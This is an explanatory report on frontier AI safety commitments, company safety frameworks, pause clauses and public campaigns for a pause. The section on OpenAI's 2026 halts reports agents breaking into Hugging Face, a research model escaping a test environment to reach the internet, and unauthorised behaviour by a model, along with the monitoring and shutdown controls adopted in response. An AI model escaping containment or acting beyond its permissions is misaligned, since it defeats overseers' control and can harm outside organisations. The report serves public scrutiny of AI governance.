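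An earlier promise was harder to check. At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the institute access.

### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States, Europe and South Korea. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called this range a "world first" in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

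The AGORA database of AI policy documents includes the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company's framework has to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

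The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies, but they should still share those details with governments. A company that changes its approach has to publish its reasons.

The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, though with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. They cover only frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a company with weaker models could argue that it has little to report. They provide for no inspections or penalties. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), logs only two updates, the original publication and the addition of new signatories.

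The four new signatories, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, brought the total to 20. MLex (2025) named them on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit.

### Who published a framework

The main public record of compliance comes from METR, an independent evaluator that first proposed such frameworks in 2023. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

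| What the company did | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one after the summit but before signing | Magic | 1 |
| Published one after signing, or at about the same time | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 8 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

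IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks. Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its own devices.

The pledge did not prompt all 12 frameworks. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024. The first three came before the Seoul text, which drew on them, so those companies were promising to do something they had already done. Google DeepMind published only days before the summit and may have been preparing for it, in which case the table slightly understates the pledge's effect.

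The best evidence comes from the 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed. Seven of them (54%) had published one by March 2025, if xAI's draft counts. The timing suggests the deadline mattered. The deadline was the summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, according to a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The exception was Naver, which published in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

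Some of the seven might eventually have written a framework without the pledge. The European Union was preparing rules for the most capable models, and large customers may have wanted to know how developers handled severe risks. But the EU rules did not apply until August 2025, so they do not explain why several companies published in the same week of February.

Comparison with companies that never signed provides only weak evidence that signing makes a difference. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which had signed. The three Chinese signatories had not published one either, so conditions in China could explain why neither group did.

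The deadline seems to have had little effect on companies once it passed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same 12 companies in March and December 2025, and none of the eight that had missed the deadline published a framework in those nine months. By December, OpenAI's framework was no longer labelled a beta version and xAI's was no longer a draft. The Future of Life Institute's evidence, which covers seven of the signatories up to 3 June 2026, shows that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

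Mistral may have an unpublished safety framework. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Doing so could satisfy the regulator, but it would not meet Mistral's Seoul commitment to publish one.

The companies that missed the deadline seem to have faced few consequences. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, wrote in the British government's announcement that the company looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit, but METR's list includes no framework from Inflection. The company had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before signing and may no longer have been developing frontier models. Even so, neither government removed it from the list of signatories.

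### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline by publishing a framework with little detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each of the 12 frameworks for the same nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 | None |
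| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

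Six frameworks contain all nine elements. Three of them come from the companies that had frameworks before Seoul, and the others from G42, Meta and Microsoft, which wrote theirs afterwards. The pledge probably led these later companies to write frameworks about as complete in outline as the earlier ones.

Cohere's framework has only four of the nine. It concentrates on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious matters for a company that sells AI to businesses, but under the Seoul commitments, frameworks were supposed to address severe risks, set thresholds and include a promise to halt. Cohere published a framework as required, but left out much of what it was supposed to contain.

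The frameworks also differ in how they define danger. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

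Meta's 2025 framework measured risk by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives a novice dangerous help, and a company's new model gives the same help. The new model would add danger relative to OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that it adds no danger, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. That argument has some merit when the harm is already unavoidable. But if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

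In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

A company can score low without breaking its promises, because the Seoul text does not require most of what the 65 criteria cover. AI risk management is also much younger than risk management in aviation. The scores are based only on what companies wrote.

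Some findings bear directly on the Seoul text, under which people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, despite promising in Seoul to explain such changes.

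Companies have kept revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, most recently version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute reports that several leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, but that four of them weakened their promises to pause. The institute's reviewers still wanted to know who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement, and they urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

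There is much less evidence that companies follow their frameworks. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating, at least, comes from the company's own answers to a survey. The Seoul commitments gave no outsider the right to check such answers.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

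Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The first version of the card was short and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published a more detailed version later that month.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to say which outside organisations had tested each model and when.

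Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, with testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and others. It had earlier described the March release as experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

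Both sides could find support in the text. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google may well have done so. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits but set no deadline, so a report published three weeks after the release does not clearly break that promise.

The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. Once millions of people have access, an outside expert who finds a serious gap in the tests can do little to prevent harm. If a company can postpone its report by calling a widely available model experimental, the commitment to transparency has little force when it matters most. Companies could have avoided the dispute by agreeing in Seoul on a definition of deployment and promising to publish by the date a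 model was deployed.

The commitments included no process for resolving the disagreement. The British government had helped to negotiate the text but had no formal role in judging breaches, so the parliamentarians could only appeal to Google and the public.

### xAI's missed date

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models that the company had not started developing. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. That date passed without one, and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, drew attention to the delay.

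xAI published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late. It had already released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, on 9 July, without a final policy for deciding whether the model was safe to release.

This case is simpler than Google's because xAI had set its own date. Whether the company had also broken its Seoul commitment depends on whether a draft counts as a framework. The commitment doesn't mention drafts, but it requires companies to explain how they will reduce risks and what they will do at their thresholds. A draft that excluded every model the company was building could hardly do that. The Midas Project concluded that most of the original signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

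The commitment may still have had some effect on xAI, because it set a deadline and gave critics stronger grounds for complaint when the company missed it. xAI eventually published its framework, though it is unclear whether criticism or approaching regulation was the main reason.

xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds, which many others lack. But METR quotes it as describing procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a decision about release, although METR counts the framework as including conditions for halting a release. The thresholds are easy to check, but they do little to restrain xAI if it has not said what it will do when a model exceeds them.

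### China's separate commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar promises by signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed body. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the signatories. The commitments therefore included important developers that were not on the Seoul list.

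The companies promised to assess models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks and checks on alignment. They also promised to set up ways to manage security flaws and fix them promptly. An updated version in July 2025 called for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

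Outsiders can confirm who signed and what they promised, but little about what happened next. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. If so, it did some of what the commitments ask, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests were or how the company responded to the results.

Chinese law makes the effect of the commitments even harder to isolate. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register many of their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that tests a chatbot may therefore be obeying the law and would have run the tests without a pledge. The legal tests deal mainly with content, discrimination and individual rights, so tests for whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or lead to loss of human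 control would be better evidence that the commitments had an effect, if companies disclosed them.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a safety framework that other developers could adopt. It is close to what the Seoul text describes. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger precautions, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on further development or release. These lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments. Its work suggests that China had the technical knowledge to write such documents, and that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI lacked frameworks for some other reason.

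Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks and test for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai for largely leaving such matters to the government. Leaving them to the government may be reasonable for a company whose regulator already decides what it can release, but it gives foreign governments and rival developers little assurance about how the company would handle a dangerous model.

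### How the summits changed

The Seoul commitments relied on later summits to keep pressure on companies. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the EU also set out to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit. If they had succeeded, companies could have measured their own thresholds against a common standard.

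The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, public benefits and the environment. The summit's closing statement only noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier meetings. Company frameworks were due the day the summit opened, but the governments did not announce there which companies had met the deadline.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, although Britain had started the summits and obtained the companies' promises. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. China signed in Paris, though it had not signed the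 governments' declaration in Seoul (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

Neither refusal cancelled the companies' commitments, and Britain objected partly because it considered the statement too weak. But most of the leading signatories are American, and their government had made clear that safety was not its top priority. A company that ignored its framework could now expect less criticism from Washington than in May 2024.

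India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. A group of frontier developers and Indian AI companies made new voluntary commitments there. They agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing of how well AI works in different languages and cultures, especially in poorer countries.

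The multilingual testing promised in New Delhi could improve safety as well as usefulness, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less. The promised information on how people use AI would help researchers who now depend on surveys. But the New Delhi commitments do not require companies to set thresholds for severe risks or to report on the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and they set no new deadline for signatories that had never published a framework.

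## Company promises to pause at dangerous capability levels

The companies that signed in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. A pause clause is the part of a company's safety framework that sets out when the company will stop developing or deploying a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since first publishing them. In 2026, OpenAI found that a model might have reached one of the company's most serious thresholds, and Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own.

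### From threshold to halt

Under a pause clause, a company defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training the model or delays its release until they are.

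A promise to pause can be useful even if the company never has to stop, because the prospect of a delay gives staff a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a "forcing function" and counts it as a success of the earlier versions. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger protections were ready, so Anthropic released the model with them and did not have to pause.

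Every step depends on the company's own judgement. Tests can miss an ability, and a model can improve a lot between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. In 2024 the company dropped the number because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three.

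### What Anthropic's policy used to promise

In its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

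The promise was always conditional. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, though it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. It also changed some requirements shortly before they applied. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in the security standard it was about to use. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

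Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The measures that would keep catastrophic risk reliably low became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

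Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
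| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is my reading of what the appendix omits.

Anthropic thinks this situation "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. An outsider could hardly show that the company had not considered a pause.

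In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside reviewers must examine a heavily redacted report on highly capable models. If a decision to go ahead relies mainly on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve it. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

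In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up one safety promise. Two days after that version took effect, the company kept another by refusing the Pentagon's terms, at considerable loss to itself.

### The other three frameworks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower, and could continue developing only those rated high or lower. The April 2025 version kept a firm rule for the top level, under which OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

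That version also added an exception allowing OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions give outsiders more to check than Anthropic's promise to consider a pause.

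Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take extra precautions. In February 2025 it wrote only that its response "may involve" such a hold. It added that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Although the promise to stop had become weaker, a later revision extended the framework to more risks, including manipulation and misalignment.

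Under Meta's 2025 framework, staff were to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" meant that this promise depended from the start on what rivals' models could do.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute examined these changes in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

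The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers argued that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concerns about advanced AI. The grades also depend heavily on judgement, because each reviewer could decide how to weight each indicator. But anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the texts.

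The texts most clearly support the claim that Anthropic weakened its promise, because it removed its general commitment to stop unilaterally. "Weakened" also fairly describes OpenAI's new exception and Google DeepMind's softer wording, but both changes date from early 2025 and were not part of a sudden retreat in 2026. The evidence is less clear for Meta, whose original pledge already depended on what rivals' models could do. The institute's key findings do not specify what Meta changed.

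Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers can adapt these models and add the safety controls they need, and Mistral sees a danger in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone. This may be a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it does not affect the finding about pause pledges, which concerns four other companies, or explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework. Open release arguably makes a pause clause more important, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

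### Why stopping alone can look worse than continuing

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by citing the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described. It argued that a developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do useful safety research, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

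In an invented example, developers A and B have both reached a dangerous threshold and must decide whether to stop. The scores measure how good each outcome is for each company, including its share of the harm from any accident, with A's score first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A continues | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B continues, A scores 1 by stopping and 3 by continuing. If B stops, A scores 6 by stopping and 7 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both continue and score 3, although both would have scored 6 by stopping.

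A could instead promise to stop only if B does, and to restart if B cheats. This protects A from being left behind. If B makes the same promise and each can see what the other is doing, neither can gain much by cheating. They then get 6 each if both stop and 3 each if neither does, so both should stop.

Without good verification, A has to rely on B's word. If *p* is the probability that B has really stopped, A's average score from stopping is:

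6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*

If A refuses to stop, both companies continue and A scores 3. Stopping is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 0.4. If being left behind scored −9 instead of 1, *p* would have to be greater than 0.8.

The two companies also need the same trigger. Suppose A's threshold concerns the speed of AI research and B's concerns cyberattacks. A reaches its threshold in March but continues because B, which has not reached its own, is still working. When B reaches its threshold in September, it continues because A never stopped. Both companies have kept their promises, yet neither has paused. The Future of Life Institute similarly criticises executives' public calls for a slowdown for not specifying what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

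The example leaves out harm that a company can cause regardless of what its rivals do. If a developer's agents are breaking into other organisations' computers, stopping the agents prevents damage even if every competitor carries on. The developer also has reason to stop because it could face lawsuits and lose customers.

### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI attributed the first halt to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

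Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. If staff who receive the most serious alerts cannot establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has found to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals (Fortune, 2026).

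The break-in prompted the first restrictions, since OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. That conclusion led it to monitor all use of Astra with tools, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI's announcement did not invoke the framework's rule on halting development, and some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

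Despite the new controls, agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment in September, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model had gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This time the pause was clearly a response to an incident.

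OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

During the second halt, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The company announced the delay a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome, and a day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, which gave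 it a political reason to look careful. Researchers' concerns prompted the delay, but Jain's statement did not link it to a particular threshold in the framework.

That August, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic instead argued that its own safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

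### Anthropic meets its research threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation could plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

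Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic has found this threshold difficult to define. In February 2026 it defined it as a model's ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It changed the definition in April and again in July, when it decided that AI assistance would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. The changes may be honest clarifications, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company's models are approaching the threshold or the company is moving it.

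On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the filing covered the company's progress as a whole.

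After an 11-week study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The results also provide little evidence about work without clear right answers.

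METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its decision.

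METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold earlier, by 15 July. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97, which in Anthropic's example would mean growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low.

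These reviews are a benefit of Anthropic's newer approach. In May, METR publicly criticised the company's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Without access to the private reports, METR could not have checked Anthropic's reasoning so closely.

Anthropic's written policy, not an incident, prompted its determination in November. Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, but the policy lists work it plans to do, including ambitious security research, closer checks on its models' alignment, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats. Under its 2025 promise, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, although that version defined the threshold differently. Now it has to delay only if it is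 clearly ahead of its rivals or has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk.

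## Open letters and public campaigns for a pause

Campaigners have asked all developers to pause together instead of relying on each company's own promise to do so. They organised three large public appeals between March 2023 and October 2025, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

### The three appeals

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and that governments should impose one if the laboratories refused. It quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now." According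 to Fortune (2023), the letter also asked governments for liability rules, money for safety research and new regulators.

More than 1,000 people signed the letter within days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total later passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

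The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. This time the organisers checked each signatory by email or through personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

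In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until building it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 800 people had signed the statement when the institute published it, and the total later passed 100,000. The signers included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

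| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Ban the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, then governments | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duration | At least six months | Not specified | Until there is scientific agreement and public support |
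| Heads of leading laboratories who signed | None | Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | None |

### Why the laboratory heads signed only one

The March letter would have required Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to stop some of their most valuable work and trust each other to do the same. They could sign the May statement without committing their companies to anything, even if they believed that the best way to reduce the risk was to build powerful AI first and do it carefully.

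They may also have had sincere objections to the March letter. Altman told a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that he preferred audits and safety standards to a fixed pause, and asked what developers were supposed to do when the six months ended. Two weeks later he signed the statement, which did not call for a pause.

The short text suited the Center for AI Safety, which wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. A longer statement would have given people more to disagree with. But the brevity also meant that nobody could break the statement. A signatory could support a complete halt, a licensing system or simply more research, and a company that doubled its spending on new models the next day would not have contradicted the text.

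### What developers did next

No developer announced a pause in response to the March letter. OpenAI came closest to complying, since Altman told the Senate that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he disagreed with the letter's approach and did not present OpenAI's plans as a response to it. OpenAI had also waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, so a gap before the next large training run was probably normal for the company.

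Google announced on 10 May that it was still training Gemini, its next major model. In December it released the first versions and reported that the largest outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. At least part of Gemini's training therefore took place during the proposed pause.

Unlike the biologists who put off their own experiments in 1974, the signatories had little work of their own to pause. Musk had registered xAI the month the letter came out and announced it in July. Emad Mostaque also signed, and his company, Stability AI, released new language models in April. These were far smaller than GPT-4, so releasing them was consistent with the pause he had endorsed. Some Google DeepMind researchers signed too, but they didn't control their employer's plans.

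Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected companies to stop. He thought many executives privately wanted a pause but could not risk pausing alone.

The companies whose heads signed the May statement also continued to train new models. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models within two months of the October 2025 statement.

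### Public and expert opinion

Polls found support for a pause, though how much depended on the question. In early April 2023, YouGov told roughly 20,000 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of profound risks, then asked respondents whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% did. Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults and found 51% in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against.

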